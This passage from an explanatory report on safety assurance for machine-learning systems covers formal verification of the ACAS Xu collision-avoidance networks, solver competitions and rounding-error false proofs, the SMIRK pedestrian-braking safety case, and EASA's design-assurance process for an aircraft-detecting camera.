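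If the states of all 300 units were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, could then determine whether any input in a region breaks a given rule. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, a 91-digit number and too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

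A tiny network from their paper, with one input x and two hidden units, is enough to show the procedure:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose engineers want y to stay below 0.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. They give the solver the opposite statement, and it looks for an x in that range that makes y 0.5 or more.

1. The solver starts with every value at zero. Since y is too low, it raises y to 0.5.
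2. Because y must equal a + b, it raises a to 0.5.
3. Now a is 0.5 while x is still 0, which breaks the rule for the first unit, so the solver raises x to 0.5.
4. With x at 0.5, b is 0 and every equation holds. The solver reports x = 0.5 as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network.

Suppose instead that the limit is 1.5. Neither a nor b can exceed 1, but this only shows that y is at most 2, so the solver has to split the problem into cases. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, b is zero and y equals x, so y cannot exceed 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, a is zero and y equals −x, which again cannot exceed 1. Both cases contradict the statement that y reaches 1.5, so the solver has proved the property for every x in the range.

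Reluplex delays splitting. It lets a unit break its rule temporarily, repairs it as in step 3, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. After each split, it recalculates the range of values that other units can take, which often forces them into one state. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

### Ten properties and their results

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The third, φ3, is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. With distances in feet, angles in radians, speeds in feet per second and s for the score of an advisory, it becomes:

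If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}.

The solver looked for an input in this region for which "clear of conflict" had the lowest score. It proved that none exists in any of the 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours altogether. The full results, counted in networks, were mixed:

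| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear" score stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| φ2: in the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| φ3: for an intruder ahead and approaching, never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| φ4: for a slower intruder ahead and flying away, never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| φ5: for a near intruder approaching from the left, "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
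| φ6 and φ10: for a far-away intruder, "clear" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| φ7: with large vertical separation, never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| φ8: with large vertical separation after "weak left", either "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| φ9: for a nearby intruder after "weak right", "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 35 violations of φ2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst after an earlier turn even if the intruder is far away. The proof tool had exposed a mistake in the requirement, which validation would normally find. The violation of φ8 was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table's for that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network, after which every property of that network would need a new proof.

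The region in φ3 makes up about one part in 40 million, by volume, of the range of inputs that the networks accept. A million and a half test points spread evenly over that range would probably miss it, so proof adds something here that random testing would not. But someone had to think of the region first, and the ten properties leave most of the input range uncovered.

### What solvers can do now

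Proof tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Researchers compare them at VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run all the tools on the same problems with fixed time limits. The 2025 competition had 8 teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

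The ACAS Xu networks are now among the easier tests. The competition's version has 186 problems, because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. Three tools solved every problem within the 116-second limit for each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network on φ1, though on older hardware. Like Reluplex, α,β-CROWN splits problems into cases, but it uses a graphics processor to calculate upper and lower bounds for many cases at once.

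The tools also handle far larger networks. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million weights, and it solved 94% of the problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

### From advisories to collisions

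All ten properties concern a single run of a network, but safety depends on what happens to two aircraft over the next minute or two, as the system issues a new advisory every second. In φ3, for example, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet a second or more, so if they are at the same height they will meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so the network's advisory is sensible but comes far too late to prevent a collision.

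Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used closed-loop verification, which checks the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once. A real system would also face sensor noise, manoeuvring intruders and slow pilots.

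They worked backwards from the collisions. They defined an unsafe state as one in which the aircraft had less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation, and divided all such states into 1.27 million small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It rounded those positions and speeds to a grid, ran the networks on the rounded values and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. Then it went back another second. If no earlier states remained, the group was unreachable. If the program got back to a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system first becomes active, it had found a complete path to a collision.

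It usually found one in less than a minute, and the collision also happened when Bak and Tran replayed the encounter without rounding. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, and the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but this was too late. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, an aircraft was already moving out of an intruder's path when the system turned it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

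Simulation is poor at finding such cases. When the aircraft started at different heights, 1.5 million random encounters contained an average of 0.07 collisions, so most batches of that size had none. By the 3/p rule, a batch with no collisions supports a collision rate below 1 in 500,000 for encounters of that kind, and that estimate would be correct even though the design fault remained.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe for part of its range, when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second (roughly 680 to 820 mph). Most uncrewed aircraft fly slower than this, so an operational design domain limited to these speeds would be nearly useless. The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs the way the proof assumes. It checks for collisions once a second, and two aircraft at these speeds can close by more than 2,000 feet between checks.

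The study is strong evidence against these prototype networks, because anyone can replay the counterexamples. It is weaker evidence against compressing the table, because Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the table, which may have some of the same faults.

### Rounding errors and faulty solvers

A proof can also fail within the region of inputs it covers. Solvers usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every calculation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that this difference can produce false proofs, using image classifiers and a solver meant to prove that no small change to a picture would alter the classifier's answer.

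The researchers first dimmed a picture until the solver could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the classifier's answer. They then had the solver find the permitted change that came closest to altering it. Finally, they added random changes of about two ten-millionths of the brightness range until rounding changed the answer, producing a picture that the proof had ruled out. Different software for running the same network rounds differently, so they had to search separately for each version. A proof may therefore not carry over when engineers move a network to a new processor.

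Jia and Rinard searched deliberately for borderline cases, which would be much rarer in ordinary use. A property that holds by a wide margin should survive rounding, but engineers have to calculate how large the rounding error could be before relying on that margin. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors also affected their own tool, Reluplex, which measured its accumulated error and corrected it when it passed one millionth. They said this increased confidence but did not guarantee a correct result. Bak and Tran avoid much of the difficulty because their method only has to run the networks.

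Solvers can have ordinary bugs too. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. These counts may be too low, because the organisers can catch a false proof only if they know the answer in advance or another tool finds a counterexample.

On one set of 200 image-classifier problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The people who set the problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so nothing contradicted ACT and it received full marks. It had also given ten wrong answers on other problems. ACT may be better at this kind of network, but the score alone is not enough to establish that. This is a reason to follow Hawkins and colleagues' advice to consider the tools behind each piece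 of evidence. One solution is for solvers to write out each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

### Using the network only where the proof holds

Proving a network correct in most situations is not enough to justify installing it on its own. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid design that makes such a partial proof useful. The network gives the advisory where engineers have verified its behaviour, and a conventional safety net based on the original table takes over everywhere else.

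Suppose engineers divide the input range into small boxes. For each box, a solver tries to prove that the network gives only advisories that the table would also give there. The engineers delete that part of the table if the proof succeeds, and keep it if the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time. On board, a short program looks up which box the aircraft is in and selects the network or the table. Programmers can specify and test that program with conventional methods.

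The memory limit determines how much the engineers have to prove. The table needs about 2,400 megabytes if each number takes four bytes, but only 120 megabytes are available, and the networks use less than 3 of them. The remaining space can hold about 5% of the table, so the proofs would have to cover the other 95%. Where a proof is unfinished, the aircraft must carry that part of the table, which uses memory but doesn't reduce safety. A faster solver can finish more proofs, so the aircraft can carry less of the table.

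The hybrid architecture is a systems engineering solution more than a mathematical one. It changes the claim the network must support from "the aircraft avoids collisions" to "the network agrees with the table in these boxes", which a solver can check. Existing evidence for the table, such as millions of simulated encounters, can then support the claim about collisions. But the hybrid system inherits the table's faults, so if the table turns an aircraft back into an intruder's path, the hybrid system will too. Requiring agreement also loses the benefit in cases where the network does better than the table. In one simulated encounter, Julian and colleagues' network avoided a near collision by alerting seven seconds earlier than the table.

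Aviation does not yet have a settled way to present such evidence to regulators. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) uses ACAS Xu to try out reusable patterns for safety arguments, based on the work of a joint European and American group drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation.

### Why nobody can prove a claim about every pedestrian

ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof because it has only five inputs, all physical quantities, so engineers can express a condition such as "the intruder is directly ahead" as limits on an angle. A colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 inputs, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers therefore cannot specify which inputs a solver should search, and a faster solver would not change that.

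Most image problems in the competition therefore cover small changes to a particular picture. In one set, based on the object detector YOLO, the solver must prove that a simplified detector will still find the same object after any permitted change to the picture. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 of these. This is useful evidence that slight noise will not make the detector lose an object in those pictures. The proofs do not cover new pictures of the same object, such as a person who has taken two more steps or put on a different coat.

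Even these modest guarantees of resistance to small changes may come with more errors on unchanged pictures, which would be a poor trade-off for a pedestrian brake. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier, trained to make proof easier, that labels 84% of its unchanged test pictures correctly. A solver can prove that its label stays correct for 66% of the pictures if every colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another version, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, labels 57% correctly and has proofs for 35%.

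Some researchers get closer to a general statement by adding a second network that generates pictures. In one set of competition problems, this generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera picture of a vehicle at that distance. The solver then has only five inputs to consider, as in ACAS Xu. It has to prove that the first network's distance estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

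Such a proof covers every picture the generator can make within the stated limits. Engineers have to assume separately that those pictures include everything a real camera will capture, and they can support that assumption only with data. A generator that never draws reflective strips would leave the same gap as testing with IIHS's standard dummy. Developers of camera systems therefore rely more on statistical bounds and on monitors that flag unfamiliar pictures.

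## SMIRK: a full safety case for a pedestrian detector

Companies rarely publish complete safety cases. A safety case can reveal a system's design to competitors or attackers, and writing one takes a large team a long time (Sivakumar, *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2024). SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, is an exception. Swedish researchers and engineering companies built it in a two-year project because the field had no open example to study. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete safety case for the system's learned component, and the project released the code and 185 gigabytes of images. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

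The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) on an empty single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. SMIRK has to recognise only upright people, so someone lying on the road is outside its scope.

### Radar, detector and monitor

SMIRK goes through five steps before it brakes:

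1. A simulated radar tracks objects ahead. Conventional code calculates when the car would hit each one and passes on any object less than four seconds away. At 70 km/h, a stationary object is then about 78 metres from the car.
2. A learned detector searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. It is a small version of YOLO, with about 7.5 million weights, and draws a box around any pedestrian it finds.
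3. A learned monitor checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
4. A short set of hand-written rules rejects physical nonsense, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the object passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers (at most 1,024 here) and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Because it is trained on pedestrians, it rebuilds similar pedestrians well and other things badly. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and does not brake. It then keeps rejecting that object regardless of later images.

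The monitor runs only after the detector reports a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but never start it, even if the detector has missed someone. This can prevent braking when the detector mistakes a traffic cone for a pedestrian. However, each time the monitor wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, it adds another miss.

The team first gave the monitor the whole camera image. That worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or cube changed too little of the image for the monitor to detect. Checking only the box around the detected object solved this. The monitor still could not reliably tell cylinders from people within 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range.

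### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A braking system like SMIRK can also cause harm when every part works as designed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022 to cover this kind of harm. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". The specification can be insufficient, as when Uber failed to provide for people crossing between crosswalks, or the electronics can perform insufficiently, as when a detector often misses people in dark clothes. The standard excludes deliberate abuse and functions that engineers already know how to test, such as airbags.

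Under ISO 21448, developers verify the function by testing known hazardous scenarios and validate it by searching for unknown ones. They assess the risk of each new scenario they find and change the function if the risk is unacceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), applies similar thinking to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. It addresses three sources of dangerous behaviour in these systems' AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. In SMIRK, an output insufficiency would be a missed child, a systematic error might be a bug in the code that crops the image, and a random hardware error might be a corrupted weight in memory. The specification describes properties that developers can use to argue for safety, but does not cover particular methods, such as deep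 neural networks, in detail.

Both documents may soon change. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, and ISO/PAS 8800 followed on ISO's list in February 2026.

### Six stages and 34 artefacts

ISO 21448 leaves each developer to decide how to collect evidence and argue that it is enough. The SMIRK team combined a draft of that standard with a University of York method that is more specific about learned components. The method, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), has six stages, which use or produce 34 artefacts, such as documents, data sets and test results. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template in goal structuring notation with their own claims and evidence. If a test exposes a problem, they return to an earlier stage.

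| AMLAS stage | Main artefacts for SMIRK | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System description; operational design domain; safety requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in the stated conditions |
| 2. Safety requirements | Numerical requirements; inspection results | The numbers preserve the intent of the allocated requirements |
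| 3. Data | 20 data requirements; three data sets; generation log; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | Trained model; development log; internal test results | The team developed the model appropriately |
| 5. Model verification | Independent test results; log of the test strategy | The model meets its safety requirements on images that had no part in its development |
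| 6. Deployment | Operational scenarios; system test results; log of known errors | The component still meets its requirements inside the complete brake |

The component here means the detector, the monitor and the code around them. AMLAS assumes that engineers have allocated the right safety requirements to the component. It leaves the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system, which frameworks such as York's SACE address.

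### From a missed pedestrian to a data set

The scoping stage began with a hazard workshop, which found that SMIRK could hurt someone by missing a pedestrian or by braking needlessly (the team calls this ghost braking). The participants rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

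In the second stage, the team set numerical requirements to address the first hazard. Within 50 metres, the component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians, counted image by image. Another requirement limits misses in quick succession. The camera supplies ten images a second, and in 99% of five-image sequences, the component must miss the pedestrian no more than once. Reviewers from the partner organisations then inspected the requirements individually before comparing their findings at a meeting. The inspection exposed gaps and led to added requirements to recognise pedestrians whatever their size and appearance.

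The third stage turns requirements for the model into requirements for the data. The team's traceability matrix links the 7% limit to a single data requirement, that the images represent every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. For SMIRK, those types were limited to the ones in the simulator's catalogue: six adults in casual or business clothes, one boy and one male road worker.

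Scripts ran each of these eight figures through the same 616 scenarios, which varied the figure's speed, direction and distance from a stationary car. They also generated 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to test for ghost braking. The team wanted the mix of figures to resemble the people who die in Swedish pedestrian accidents, but with a higher share of women for fairness. Four of the figures are men, three are women and one is a child, while men account for 57% of the deaths, women for 31% and children for 12%.

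That balance holds only for all the images together. The team divided them into separate sets by figure, so that no figure appeared in more than one:

| Data set | Human figures | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, road worker | Cube, pyramid |

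Splitting by figure makes the test harder than splitting at random, which would have put almost identical pictures of the same figure in every set. It also means the detector and the monitor trained on three adults and no children or road workers.

In the fourth stage, developers at the engineering company Semcon trained the detector and set the confidence score it needed to report a pedestrian. Engineers at another company, Infotiv, who had not taken part in the development, carried out the fifth stage. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence from the developers when the model is more critical. They also describe verification data as meant to test a model "to breaking point", with an emphasis on difficult conditions. SMIRK's verification images came from the same scripts as its training images, so only the figures and shapes were new.

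### A road worker the monitor rejects

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. These are the main results on the verification data:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
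| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the detector produced twice as many false detections as the limit allows. About half were pyramids, and the rest were children whose boxes it had drawn badly. A detection counts as correct only if the drawn box and the true box overlap on at least half of the area they cover together. Braking for a badly boxed child would still be right, so this count overstates ghost braking. The monitor rejected every pyramid and cube, which cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23.

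But it also raised the number of misses at that range from 210 to 2,972. The component then failed the team's written requirement on successive misses, which set a limit of 1%. It passed the test only because the testers applied a limit of 3%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The margin on correct detections also looks narrow, mostly because the team divided by all images, including nearly 6,000 without a pedestrian. The component detected the pedestrian in 98% of the images that contain one.

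The results for each figure, at all distances, are more revealing:

| Figure | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |

Borg and colleagues examine the boy most closely. Over 90% of the component's failures to detect him happened when he was more than 80 metres away, where he covers only a few pixels and the requirements don't apply. Within 80 metres, the component missed him in 0.6% of images, well inside the limits.

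The road worker is the more serious problem. The detector alone found him more reliably than anyone else, but the monitor rejected him in 2,546 images, 92% of all the misses it added. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres. The paper gives no separate total for the road worker at that range, but he went through the same scenarios as the other two figures, so he should appear in about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images, or 29,000. On that estimate, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of images, which exceeds the 7% limit it met on average. The result also conflicts with the requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

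The likely cause is that the monitor was trained only on people in casual and business clothes, although Borg and colleagues do not analyse this. The catalogue has only one road worker, so nobody can tell whether his clothing or something else about the figure triggered the rejections. Although the 67,609 images are strong evidence about this computer-generated man, they are very weak evidence about road workers in general.

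Adding the road worker to the training data would probably stop the rejections. The team would then need a new figure to test whether the monitor had improved in general, and the catalogue has only eight figures. IIHS's experiment with reflective strips found a similar weakness in production cars, affecting some of the people most likely to be standing on a road.

### Twenty-five simulated encounters

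For the sixth stage, the team tested the whole braking system in motion. The figure, its position, speed and direction, and the car's speed could be combined in 2,430 ways. The team picked 25 combinations that together included every pair of values at least once, such as a child and a fast car. They also ran each scenario again with random changes of up to 10%.

SMIRK started braking in all 25 original scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. The two collisions count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to brake. In one, a pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before the impact. SMIRK also passed the 13 scenarios in which a cone or other shape crossed the road.

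In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car started at 16 metres a second and hit her at 15.99. The short distance alone does not explain this, because a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second should have slowed to about 11 metres a second, even with half a second before the brakes took effect. The radar may have reported her late, or the simulated brakes may have responded slowly. A real project would need to find out which, because either could affect other encounters.

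By the 3/p rule, 25 successes support only the claim that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 12% of similar encounters. Four of the 25 tests involved the road worker, and SMIRK braked each time. If it failed to brake for him in one encounter out of ten, it would still pass all four tests about two-thirds of the time. The system tests are better at showing that the parts work together than at detecting a weakness in one subgroup.

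### What the simulator and the driver leave open

AMLAS requires developers to show that their test platform represents the platform the system will run on. SMIRK satisfies this easily because it is meant to run in the simulator. For a real car, Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that these gaps do not matter for safety. Borg and colleagues acknowledge they have not systematically analysed how their safety case would carry over to a real vehicle. They expect the requirements to transfer better than the work on data and deployment.

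The SMIRK team's own caveats suggest how much would change. Simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the detector trained on almost no examples of things that resemble people, such as signposts, bushes or animals. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and every other shape has a simple spherical one, which may have affected the system tests. In earlier work, members of the team found that similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators.

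The tiny operational design domain was reasonable for a demonstration, and it kept an already large safety case feasible for a research project. But it excludes darkness, traffic and groups of people.

SMIRK has even less human-factors evidence. The workshop rated a missed pedestrian as easy to control because the driver can brake, and SMIRK also relies on the driver whenever the monitor rejects an object. Both points assume that the driver is watching the road, the assumption that failed in Tempe. Under AMLAS, developers should consider human oversight and overreliance on automation when they allocate safety requirements. The SMIRK team did not study drivers, and gave usability a low priority because the brake works in the background without an interface. In a real car, the road worker's safety would therefore depend on an untested assumption that the driver was paying attention.

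### Where a number like 93% comes from

The requirement for 93% correct detections came from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, not from an accident rate or a level of risk that anyone had judged acceptable. The team then checked that SMIRK could achieve it, which is sensible but does not establish how good the detector has to be. Most of the other numbers come from earlier research on pedestrian detection.

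The numbers are also poorly matched. A detector that missed pedestrians in 7% of images, independently each time, would meet the 93% requirement. But it would miss twice or more in about 4% of five-image sequences, which would break the 1% limit on successive misses.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, finds little about how such numbers follow from safety goals in earlier studies, including the one from which the SMIRK team adapted its requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the subject, and its August 2024 draft has sections on choosing thresholds and deriving safety requirements. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes a calculation that starts from the acceptable risk. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign.

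1. Pilots also look out for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows such a failure about once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system. The share for missed signs, adjusted for the number of signs on an average flight, is 2 in 10,000.
3. The detector checks 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more.
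4. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

Setting this sum to 2 in 10,000 gives a p of about 0.124, which Pai rounds down to a requirement of at most 10% misses per image. This is laxer than SMIRK's 7%, even though it comes from a much stricter target for the whole system, because the system can tolerate six misses out of 12.

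The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that misses in successive images are independent. If the misses all fell on one sign in ten, the system would fail 500 times as often as the target allows. Pai accepts that successive images are not independent. He defends the assumption for setting requirements, but says testers must not rely on it when checking whether a detector meets them.

SMIRK's results show why. With the monitor on, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2% of images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The actual figure was 2.3%, about six times as high.

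Pai's method does not yet cover false alarms, and he warns that leaving them out makes the requirements too optimistic. SMIRK's developers would need an acceptable rate for ghost braking as well as for missed pedestrians. They could then judge whether removing 307 false detections was worth 2,762 more misses.

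## A camera that spots other aircraft, and aviation rules that scale the evidence

PilotEye is a camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft nearby. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with Avidyne, an American avionics manufacturer. Much of today's collision-warning equipment detects only aircraft that carry a compatible device, so it misses a glider without one. A camera does not require any equipment on the other aircraft. In *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, Daedalean's chief executive Bas Gouverneur predicts that PilotEye will probably be the first safety-critical civil aviation product based on machine learning.

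SMIRK's developers could borrow an accuracy target from a worked example because their car existed only in a simulator, but PilotEye needs approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Aviation regulators use what a failure could do to the people on board to determine how often it may happen and how much evidence the maker must supply.

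Daedalean first worked with EASA on two research projects about what such evidence might look like. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) covers the second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used the traffic detector as its example. EASA and Daedalean staff wrote the report together, so it is not an independent assessment, and it carries a disclaimer that readers should not expect any future approval based on it.

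### A network that sees single images

A 12-megapixel camera on the aircraft's nose takes pictures at a fixed rate. Conventional code masks out any visible parts of the aircraft, standardises the colours and cuts each picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. In each tile, a neural network draws a box around anything it classifies as an aircraft and adds a category, such as "rotorcraft" or "drone", and a confidence score. A tracker, also conventional code, links boxes from successive pictures into tracks and estimates how far away each detected aircraft is and how soon it could collide with the one carrying the camera.

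The network has no memory of earlier pictures. Cima and colleagues argue for keeping the learned part of the system as small as possible, rather than training a single network to do everything from the camera to the controls. Programmers can specify and check a tracker in the usual way, which leaves safety analysts with only one unfamiliar component.

The operational design domain covers flight in clear weather, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground. In the study, the system has two possible uses. It can show traffic to a pilot, as PilotEye does, or send the same information to the flight computer of an autonomous aircraft.

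### From a V to a W

The first joint project produced a development process for learned components, which EASA described in 2020 as a key enabler for approving them. Where the V-model goes down and up once, the new process does so twice, in the shape of a W:

1. Engineers write requirements for the whole system and allocate some of them to the learned component.
2. They collect and label images to match those requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
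3. Before training starts, they choose the measures of success, the kinds of network to try and the computers to use.
4. They train candidate networks, compare them on the validation set and pick one. This is the bottom of the first V.
5. At the middle peak of the W, they run the chosen network on the test set. They estimate how well it will do on new images and pass its typical failures to the safety analysts.
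6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, often by storing its weights with fewer digits or removing some of them. This is the bottom of the second V.
7. They check the converted network's accuracy, speed and use of memory on that computer.
8. They independently verify that the developers used the data correctly and that the data meet the requirements.
9. They test the complete system against its requirements, as at the top of an ordinary V.

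The second V exists because a network can pass every test on the developers' machines and then lose accuracy in step 6. A change of processor can alter the network's answer through rounding errors like those Jia and Rinard exploited.

Step 8 addresses mistakes that a good test score can hide. In one of Daedalean's pictures, a network looking for aircraft labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a part shaped much like a cone. If the test images contain helicopters but no cones, a network that relies on the cone shape can still score well. Cima and colleagues suggest looking for such shortcuts with tools that highlight the pixels behind a detection, but caution that these tools can create false confidence when engineers apply them without clear requirements.

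The process has had some practical trials. For example, an FAA research report applies it to a related Daedalean system that guides aircraft to a runway, and also analyzes flight tests.

### What a bound on the error is worth

In step 5, engineers have to say something about images that nobody has taken yet. Statistical learning theory offers statements of this form, called generalisation bounds. Cima and colleagues give the general pattern:

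E[m(f(x), f̂(x))] < E_in + ε

Here x is an image, f(x) is the correct answer for it and f̂(x) is the network's answer. The function m measures how wrong the network's answer is, so the left side is the average error over all the images the system will process. E_in is the average error that developers measured, and ε is an allowance for unseen images, which shrinks as the amount of data grows.

The size of ε depends on the theorem. One of the simplest applies when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose that training could have produced any one of N networks, and that developers used n independent images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the error rate on those images by no more than

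ε = √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

A detector the size of SMIRK's has 7.5 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes 240 million bits, so N is 2 to the power of 240 million and ln N is about 166 million. With a million training images and δ at 5%, ε is about 9.1. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 910 percentage points above the one measured in training, which is true of any network because an error rate can't exceed 100%. To reduce ε to one percentage point, the developers would need about 830 billion independent images.

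The bound is so loose because the theorem has to cover every network the training could have produced, including those that memorise their training images and fail on everything else. Real training seldom produces such a network, but the formula doesn't account for that. Researchers have found tighter bounds, for instance by compressing the network into fewer bits, but these are usually still far above the error rates of large image networks in tests.

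A separate test set gives a much tighter bound. If the developers choose one network before they open the test set, N is 1 and ln N is zero. With 100,000 test images, ε is then about 0.4 percentage points, however many weights the network has. If they try 1,000 networks on those images and keep the best, N is 1,000 and ε rises to 0.7 points. This is why Cima and colleagues want strict control over any comparison of models on the test set.

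An allowance of 0.4 points is still too coarse for rare errors. If the network makes no errors on the 100,000 images, the 3/p rule supports a claim that its error rate is below 0.003%, which is less than a hundredth of that allowance.

Like the 3/p rule, these figures hold only if the test images are independent and representative of those in flight. Comparing the two sets of images directly is nearly impossible, since a single tile contains 786,432 numbers. Cima and colleagues propose comparing a few quantities that engineers can measure, such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast. A difference in brightness shows that the images in flight differ from the training images, but they may still differ in other ways when brightness matches. Automatic correction can also hide a problem, because a brightened dark picture contains less detail than one taken in good light.

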